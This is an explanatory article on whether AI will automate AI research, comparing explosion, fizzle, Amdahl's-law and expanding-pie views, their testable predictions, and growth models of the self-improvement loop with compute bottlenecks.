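# Will AI Automate AI Research? What the Main Positions Predict and How to Test Them

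## What it means for AI to automate AI research

AI research, often written AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from writing code to choosing research directions. Until a few years ago, people did practically all of it. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now use AI for a growing share. AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps, running code and reading the results) write most of the code at these companies, run experiments and repair the computing infrastructure. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute. Under full automation, AI systems would do that work too, and AI research would need no human contribution.

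People single out AI research because speeding it up produces better AI, which can then do more research. Speeding up farming doesn't create this loop, because the extra grain can't do farm work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop could compress years of advances into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It says that some people in this debate see AI tools in a research lab as about as momentous as the switch from paper to digital spreadsheets.

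### The work of building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to list every task involved in making one. The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training data came in a different order. Somebody has to decide whether this hunch deserves time and computing power ahead of fifty others. The researcher then designs a test, choosing how large a model to try it on, what to compare it with, and what would count as success. To build the test, the researcher writes the code and prepares the data. Once it is running, the researcher watches for crashes and restarts it when needed. The researcher then analyzes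 the results to determine whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Finally, the researcher tells colleagues, and somebody decides whether to include the change in the main training run, which produces the finished model. That run can take three months or more, so a bad choice here can waste a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same process and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

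Toner and colleagues divide these steps between two jobs, research engineer and research scientist. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate computing power. The scientists' work relies on research judgement, the ability to choose which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, which researchers often call "taste". Epoch AI split the tasks that involve taste more finely, because people disagree about them. One of its examples is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a raw model into a useful assistant or agent.

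Some engineering work is still hard for AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures on two kinds of engineering job. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved watching training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A list of the tasks humans do now may also be a poor guide to what AI would need to do. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write summary memos for each other, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like the work of a present-day lab. Toner and colleagues mention work that falls outside such a list, including raising money, hiring, and buying or renting hardware, so a company with fully automated research could still employ many people.

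### Compute, software and the feedback loop

AI improves when developers use more computing power ("compute") or use it better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives OpenAI's early language models as an example of the first. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The second is software progress, which means gains in capability from better algorithms, data, code and methods on the same hardware.

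Researchers usually measure software progress by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Effective compute combines software progress and training compute in one number. It is training compute, the computing power used to train a finished model, multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. A developer in 2019 with ten times the training compute of a 2012 rival, and software 44 times as efficient, would have had 440 times the effective compute. Forethought admits that the measure doesn't capture every improvement. ChatGPT came from modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, so that it could hold an informative dialogue, and nobody knows how to express that improvement as a reduction in compute.

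Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas before the main training run. It competes for chips with training, serving customers and, increasingly, running the AI agents that do the research. This competition is behind much of the disagreement about automation. Agents can write code for far more experiments than people can, but those experiments still need chips to run on.

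Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce by doing more of the work and doing it faster, and the enlarged workforce then produces better AI systems. They focus on software because an improved model can be used for research almost immediately, whereas putting better chips to use takes years of work on factories and data centres. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading companies employ. This estimate covers only labour, and all these AI researchers would have to share the same compute for experiments.

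Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Compute and data may run short. Some tasks may resist automation and delay the rest of the research. And some processes take a long time, especially months-long training runs. They think the loop could overcome all four, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they say there are no empirical data on the hard-to-automate tasks.

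### From Good's argument to a company deadline

The idea of the loop is much older than the technology. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave talks on thinking machines in 1962 and 1963 and finished the resulting paper in May 1964, according to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In that paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the idea as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Good's premises don't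 justify the word "unquestionably", because a machine might be able to design a better one but need ten years to do it, or find each improvement harder than the last. Good also assumed a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity, so his argument doesn't cover the systems now at work in AI companies, which beat people at some things and fail at others.

In a livestream with Pachocki on 28 October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced two goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as worded in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second goal to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. In September 2026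 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as an AI that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. The 2028 system, as Fortune (2026) describes it, could set its own research questions, so the two goals differ largely in how much research judgement they require. Even the 2028 goal, as OpenAI words it, stops short of full automation, because the automated researcher is to work under human supervision. The company adds that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to a fully self-improving system, and that having reasons to build automated researchers does not mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

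### Four questions under one name

Much of the argument about all this goes wrong because "automating AI research" can stand for any of four questions:

1. Will AI systems do all of the work?
2. If so, when?
3. Will AI progress then be faster than it is now?
4. Will the speed-up feed on itself, so that each gain in speed brings the next?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone can expect full automation by 2030 but only a single jump in speed followed by steady progress, because ideas get harder to find as fast as the automated workforce grows. It is also possible to doubt that AI will ever do the last few tasks and still expect much faster progress from automating the rest. Epoch AI notes that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, since AI would already be helping researchers a great deal. Forecast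 dates can be ambiguous too. "2028" could mean the year an AI first completes a research project alone or the year the last human contribution becomes unnecessary, and these could be years apart.

A numerical example shows how the third question differs from the fourth. Suppose a developer used to need twelve months for a certain amount of progress and, with AI's help, now needs six. If that was a one-off gain, each later step of the same size also takes six months. If the gain repeats at full strength, the next steps take three months, six weeks and three weeks, and in theory all the steps after the first fit within a year, though in practice some physical limit would end the pattern long before then. If frictions outweigh the gains, the steps lengthen again, perhaps to eight months and then ten. Because all three cases begin with twelve months and then six, a measured doubling of speed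 answers the third question but not the fourth.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) adds to the confusion. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, found that some leading AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only improvement with no human involved. AISI reserves the term for full automation. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), an advocacy essay, uses it broadly and puts the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI. RSI hasn't started on AISI's definition, but the two may differ only in how they define the term, not on the facts.

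### Three quantities that do not move together

People also confuse three measures. The share of work done by AI is a percentage of the code, the tasks or the hours. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get the same amount done. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities rise per year, usually given as a multiple of an earlier rate. News reports tend to give the share of work, while an intelligence explosion is a claim about the pace of progress.

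Suppose a baker is trying to perfect a bread recipe. Each trial takes ten minutes of thought about what to change, fifty minutes of weighing, mixing and kneading, and four hours of rising and baking, and there is room for only one loaf at a time. The baker then buys a machine that weighs, mixes and kneads in seconds. It takes over 50 of the 60 minutes of work, or 83%. Labour uplift is six, because without the machine the baker would have to do an hour's work in ten minutes to keep up. But each trial still takes four hours and ten minutes, down from five hours, so the baker can make only 20% more loaves a week. The recipe may improve by less than that if the baker made the obvious improvements first and learns less from each new loaf.

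The oven stands for experiment compute, and the ten minutes of thought stand for research judgement. The baker could spend some of the fifty minutes the machine saves per loaf on choosing the next trial more carefully. Or the baker could test a small roll that bakes in twenty minutes and might reveal nearly as much as a full loaf. Whether AI research has small experiments that are informative enough is an open question. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but that experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

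Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a real case where all three quantities were estimated for about the same months of 2026. Fortune reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, which means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Linch cites an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that labour uplift was about 10, and surveys in which Anthropic's own staff put it at 12. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was roughly double the earlier pace, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. None of the three quantities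 could have been calculated from the others. The share is modest and the uplift large because the 26% covers only work that Claude leads, while labour uplift also includes everything that people do faster with Claude's help.

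## The main positions and what each predicts

Participants in the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had strong and conflicting views. Some expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. According to Toner and colleagues, participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The workshop report describes four of these pictures: explosion, fizzle, Amdahl's law and expanding pie.

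The models differ on whether AI ends up doing all of the research and whether the gains compound. In the explosion model, both happen. In the fizzle model, AI does more and more of the research, perhaps all of it, but the gains don't compound. People stay involved in the Amdahl model because AI never learns certain tasks, and in the expanding-pie model because new tasks keep turning up. Toner and colleagues treat all of these as forces that may operate to different degrees, so more than one model could be right. For example, a few tasks that only people can do could hold back AI research for five years. Progress could then explode when AI learns those tasks, and fizzle a year later for lack of chips.

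### Explosion: each gain brings the next

In the explosion model, AI at first does a small part of the research and makes research overall perhaps 20% more productive. This helps produce better AI, which can do a larger part. Toner and colleagues imagine the boost growing to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. AI still can't do some tasks for a while, but progress is by then so fast that it soon learns those too, and human involvement drops towards zero. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this has clearly begun when people are increasingly out of the loop and there is reason to expect progress to keep accelerating through advances that would once have taken many years.

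Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for this view in detail in a 2025 Forethought paper. They write that "software progress alone could plausibly enable faster and faster AI advancements", without any more chips. Their main evidence is that AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They concede that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation of AI may take months to train, but they argue that better algorithms reduce both obstacles. If software becomes twice as efficient, training a model of the same ability takes six weeks instead of three months, and the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind.

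This answer works only if small experiments keep giving useful results. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the problem that some of the field's biggest breakthroughs show their benefits only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might test the next idea of this kind, see no benefit and drop it. In *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article in Transformer, Davidson calls limited compute "the strongest objection" to a software intelligence explosion. He is more dismissive of the idea that a shortage of data would prevent one.

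An explosion also requires AI to do the scientists' share of the work, including the parts that seem to need originality. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research needs less originality than people suppose. He writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not have to. In his account, researchers mostly scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale it up again, and ideas like the transformer come along only occasionally. AI that was good at the routine work could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI that also had new ideas.

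The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adopted the explosion view in the autumn of 2026, having thought earlier that year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) points out that AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. This is a serious gap in mathematics, where people want to understand things, but an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works and doesn't much care why. Patiently trying one combination of known ideas after another could therefore be worth far more in AI development than in mathematics. Patel's example is again the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since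 some of its main ideas were already in circulation.

The transformer looks like an easy step partly because people now know which ideas from 2015 to combine. The comparison with mathematics also has a weak point, because a computer can check a finished proof quickly and with little compute, while testing whether a training recipe works at full scale can take months and many chips.

Some of the people associated with this view hold only part of it. Clark forecasts full automation, with a 60% chance that a frontier model will train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, but the essay gives no estimate of how much faster progress would then be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, claims only that if the present speed-up compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,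 the group behind the well-known intelligence explosion scenario *AI 2027*, holds the whole position. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said that after full automation, AI progress would probably accelerate, and more likely than not "accelerate a lot", though with some uncertainty.

### Fizzle: highly automated research that doesn't compound

In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement does too little to bring about the next. Steve Newman, one of the workshop's organisers, argued in an earlier post, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, that progress may accelerate for a time but the feedback loop "could easily peter out".

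The cause could be any of the frictions that Chan and colleagues name, including scarcer ideas, a shortage of chips and duplicated work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless. A million automated researchers would need a million different useful tasks, and some of those tasks have to wait for the results of others.

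"Fizzle" covers two quite different futures, neither of which has a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AI capabilities have been rising by 10 points a year on some scale. In an early plateau, they might rise by 12 points in the first year of heavy automation, then 5, then 1. That adds up to 18 points over three years, compared with 30 at the old pace. In a single speed-up that fades, they might rise by 30, then 20, then 12, for a total of 62, about twice what the old pace would have given.

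CSET describes a future in which capabilities plateau relatively early. By contrast, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes many who doubt an explosion as agreeing that AI progress would speed up, but thinking that something will block the explosive loop. Clark comes closest to describing an early plateau when explaining what being wrong would mean. If full automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, Clark writes, this will have revealed some fundamental deficiency in the current technology, and people will have to invent a way forward.

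A single speed-up could be so large that people who lived through this kind of fizzle might reasonably call it an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the economists' version of the compute objection. Under one assumption about how poorly labour substitutes for compute, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months.

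The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam defends the fizzle view at length in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam estimates that the loop has only about a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself, but still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology rather than plateau early. Part of the argument is that each advance takes more resources than the last, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. In that case AI would help, but progress wouldn't speed up. Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. That now looks wrong, since METR estimated in November that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But Naam's estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can produce one doubling.

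Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic of the loop, puts more weight on compute. In 2025, as a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, Erdil told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress". He also thought then that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own, which is no longer true. By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind and was appearing with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. He gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better AI working on a fixed pool of compute would produce something like ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo put the chance at over 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than you would guess from those estimates.

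Erdil also wrote Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* with Matthew Barnett. The essay calculates that R&D spending has driven only 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and concludes that automating ordinary jobs will create more economic value than automating research. That could be true whether or not AI research explodes, so the essay shouldn't be counted as a prediction of fizzle.

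### Amdahl's law: the tasks that AI can't take over

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes how much faster a program runs when engineers speed up only part of it. Let p be the share of the total time that goes into the part they can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The whole then runs this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s gets. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the work goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. So a disagreement about the last few per cent of the tasks can mean a tenfold difference in predicted speed.

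In the Amdahl model, AI automates only certain kinds of work. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI that writes code and runs experiments but can't come up with whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress then depends on how fast people do the rest, and full automation never happens. They adapted their diagrams of the Amdahl and expanding-pie models from a post by Sayash Kapoor, who took part in the workshop.

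In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Narayanan argues that AI speeds up only execution, which was perhaps a third of the work before AI. With that share, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 1.5, and the same limit would apply to AI research if it had the same make-up. METR's central estimate of a doubled pace is higher, although its range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes 1.5 and some of the doubling may not come from AI. If AI has sped up research by more than 1.5 times, either AI research contains more execution than ordinary software engineering does, or AI has begun to speed up the other layers as well.

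The best argument for the Amdahl view comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but less well for deciding which question deserves a year of effort, because no program can check the answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid gains on checkable tasks therefore don't imply gains in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. If the last 20% of tasks are different in kind, we would learn little about them from seeing the automated share rise from 50% to 80%.

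People who expect an explosion reply that AI keeps overcoming such apparent barriers. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once better ones arrived. Patel's point about training recipes is another reply, because it implies that much of AI research is checkable after all, at least for those with the resources to check it.

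In a September 2026 note, Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between these tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential, "so there will still be a human bottleneck". He doesn't base this view on the limits in creativity and judgement that AI agents showed in his team's tests, because developers might overcome them in the near future. He also considers the bottleneck a good thing because it keeps people in control. But if companies keep people in the process for safety, research could look just as the Amdahl model predicts even though AI could do it without them.

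### Expanding pie: new work for people

The Amdahl model assumes a fixed list of tasks, some of which AI never learns, while in the expanding-pie model the list grows. Each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Toner and colleagues note that under this model, research may progress very rapidly while people remain central to it.

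Narayanan's main example is evaluation, which means finding out what AI systems can do and whether they do it well. This work grows as general-purpose AI improves, because each gain in capability opens up new uses, such as legal work or journalism, where somebody has to judge the results. He expects AI researchers to spend less time building systems and more time deciding what the systems should be like, and he compares this to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. A rower both moves and steers the boat, but once engines did the moving, steering became a set of specialised jobs. He suggests that perhaps half the papers at a machine learning conference should be about evaluation, though he admits that he is "just throwing a number out there".

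Several precedents support the idea. Narayanan says that each wave of programming tools made software engineers nearly ten times as productive, yet their number grew roughly 10,000-fold because there was much more software to write. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Employment of translators has stayed roughly level, even though AI could translate almost as well as people nearly a decade ago.

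These cases show that cheaper work can create more demand for workers, but not that AI will be unable to do the new work. Unlike a programming language, AI might learn the job of the person who uses it. The expanding-pie model holds only if new human tasks appear at least as fast as AI learns the old ones. If AI learns faster every year, people could end up with each new task for only a few months. AI already does some evaluation work. Toner and colleagues describe how AI companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which would previously have required human judgement. But Narayanan thinks the harder question of which properties are desirable in the first place will resist automation.

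### What "AI as Normal Technology" claims

Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for a broader argument, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 as *AI as Normal Technology* and often contrasted with *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that people should think of AI as a tool rather than as something like a separate species. The word doesn't imply that AI will have little effect, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

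Most of the argument is about what happens after a technology leaves the laboratory. Developers first improve the underlying methods, then build products on them. Early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators, for example, gained little at first. The large gains came after about 40 years, once owners realised that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and reorganised their factories around the assembly line.

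None of this rules out automated AI research. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan says that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the lab, and that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, possibly including recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He distinguishes between recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which people tend to conflate, and argues that none of them automatically leads to the others. Even if AI had automated its own development, a cure for a disease would still have to go through clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

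Narayanan grants that near-term self-improvement could greatly increase AI's speed and efficiency, because both are easy to verify. Efficiency is also the usual measure of software progress, and the one Eth and Davidson use. By that measure, progress could accelerate dramatically even if Narayanan is right that AI lacks human creativity. Anyone comparing the two positions has to specify which kind of improvement they mean.

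### The predictions side by side

The table splits the fizzle view into its two versions. H marks a prediction that a holder of the view has made, C marks part of CSET's description of the model, and I marks an inference from how the model works. The H entries come from Eth, Davidson, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz for explosion; Newman, Naam and Erdil for the single speed-up; and Narayanan for the last two columns.

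| Observable | Explosion | Fizzle: early plateau | Fizzle: single speed-up | Amdahl | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done without human help | Rises to 100% (H) | Rises high (C) | May reach 100% (I) | Stops short of 100% (C) | High for old tasks, low for new ones (C) |
| Labour uplift | Passes 10, 100, 1,000 (C) | Rises, then levels off (I) | Can keep rising, with less and less effect on the pace (I) | Levels off at a ceiling set by human tasks (I) | High for old kinds of work, low for new kinds (I) |
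| Pace of progress at a given growth of compute | Years of progress in months (H) | Soon slows to a crawl (C) | Faster for a time (H) | Manageable (C) | Possibly very fast (C) |
| Does the pace keep rising? | Yes, through many years' worth of progress (H) | No (C) | No (H) | No, once human tasks set the pace (I) | Only while people keep up with the new work (I) |
| Gain from more compute against more labour | More AI labour pays off even with compute fixed (H) | Both pay less and less (I) | More compute pays better (H) | More people for the remaining tasks pay best (I) | More people for the new tasks pay best (I) |
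| Demand for human researchers | Falls towards zero (C) | Continues, to find a new approach (I) | Falls, since compute is the scarce input (I) | Continues, for work that is hard to specify (H) | Grows (I) and moves from building to evaluation (H) |
| Share of research spending that goes to compute | Rises (I) | No clear prediction | Rises (I) | Salaries keep a large share (I) | Salaries keep a large share (I) |

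More than half of the entries are C or I, so a surprising measurement would often count against someone's interpretation of a model, and the model's supporters could say the prediction was never theirs. The early plateau position has no H entries.

Narayanan thinks that AI could do 100% of the tasks people can specify without any sudden change in the pace of progress, because the work between the tasks would remain. A company could therefore report complete task automation without disproving the Amdahl view. AI carrying out a whole research programme, from the first question to the finished model, with nobody filling the gaps would be evidence against it.

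Spending is ambiguous evidence because, in both an explosion and a single speed-up, a company that replaces a salaried engineer with an AI agent turns some of its labour costs into compute costs. To tell the two apart, one would have to know how much of the compute runs agents and how much runs experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking spending on staff, AI agents and compute separately. They also suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for those designed mainly by people, which would show how far company leaders trust AI's research judgement.

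Hiring could mislead in the other direction. A company that laid off junior research engineers and hired more research scientists would probably be expecting to automate engineering first. But Toner and colleagues point out that in a fast transition, people could lose their role in the research before anyone changed the hiring plan. Steady recruitment is therefore weak evidence against an explosion.

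### Where all four models agree

All four models predict that AI will write a rapidly growing share of the code, because code is easy to specify and test and so should be among the first things AI takes over. CSET's description of the Amdahl model uses coding as an example of work that AI automates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change at one company. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Over the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots, and then coding agents began to write and edit entire files. Someone with any of the four views in 2023 could have predicted this sequence, so it isn't evidence for or against an explosion.

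The same is true of an early rise in labour uplift. If AI does more of the work, researchers get more done per hour, whatever happens later. Even a doubled pace of progress fits most of the models. It could be an early step in an explosion or the whole of a single speed-up. The expanding-pie model allows it, and so does Amdahl's law if AI can speed up more than half of the work. Only an early plateau is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace, and progress could still plateau later.

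## What growth models say about a self-reinforcing loop

Most attempts to quantify the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into new technology. It gives a condition for the loop to reinforce itself, which depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, how much extra researchers help, and how much research depends on compute. These quantities have to be estimated from data, and a small change in some of them changes the prediction from explosive growth to a loop that dies out.

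### Building the standard model

Let A stand for software efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach the same performance. The pace of software progress is the growth rate of A, the percentage by which it rises each year.

More research effort raises this growth rate, and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how much. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 41% more, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Progress also uses up the easy ideas, so the model multiplies the growth rate by A^(−β). If β (beta) is 1 and software becomes twice as efficient, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

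Effort combines experiment compute, K, with research labour, L. The simplest way to combine them is K^α × L^(1−α), where α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much compute matters. If α is 0, compute doesn't matter at all. If α is 0.5, doubling either input alone raises effort by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. Leaving out constants that only set the units, the whole model is:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × (K^α × L^(1−α))^λ

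As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties L to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and keeping K fixed gives:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^((1−α)λ − β)

The pace rises with A only if this exponent is positive, so (1−α)λ must exceed β. Without a compute constraint, a fully automated loop speeds up if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

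Chan and colleagues point out that better software directly adds researchers only when it reduces the compute needed to run AI models. An improvement in training efficiency gives a developer a more capable model, not more copies of the old one. To keep L proportional to A in that case, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with capability, which they call "potentially questionable". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) adds that a growth model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also spend their time making AI smarter.

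### One assumption about compute reverses the result

With β = 1 and λ = 1.5, r is 1.5. If compute doesn't matter (α = 0), the growth rate is proportional to A^0.5, so it doubles when A rises fourfold. If compute and labour matter equally (α = 0.5), the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.25), so it halves when A rises sixteenfold. If the first doubling of efficiency takes four months in both cases, the first five doublings take 11 months when compute doesn't matter and 29 months when it matters as much as labour.

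With these values, ideas get harder to find so fast that effort must rise by 59% each time A doubles just to keep a steady pace. Full automation doubles the labour each time A doubles. If only labour matters, effort doubles too, which is more than enough. If compute matters equally and stays fixed, effort rises by only 41%, which is too little. The general condition for an explosion is that r × (1−α) exceeds 1, so with α = 0.5, r would have to be above 2. Two people can therefore agree about how hard ideas are to find and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because they disagree about how much compute matters.

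In practice, compute isn't fixed. In the second case, a company that added 26% more experiment compute for each doubling of A could hold its pace steady. One that added more would speed up, but the added compute would be causing the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A company's records could therefore show rapid acceleration that doesn't meet this definition.

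A λ of 1.5 is high, since it means that doubling research effort nearly triples the pace. Ord states the model with λ at 1 or below, because some work is duplicated. Chan and colleagues nonetheless use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which are averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. Ignoring compute, they calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, the pace would be more than ten times today's.

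### When labour can't replace compute

The model so far assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, however inefficiently. Economists express this by saying that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. If the elasticity is lower, the scarcer input increasingly sets the pace. The usual formula for this case is:

effort = (α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one, and when it is below zero, a fixed amount of compute caps effort, however many AI researchers there are. The table lists the cap on the pace of software progress for several values of ρ, assuming labour and compute matter equally at the start and the pace is proportional to effort. Most of the caps come from Davidson's 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks.

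| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace with fixed compute (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No cap |

Epoch AI used a substitution parameter of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end early. But the cap is sensitive to the elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.91 multiplies the cap by 32, and telling those two values apart would take very good data.

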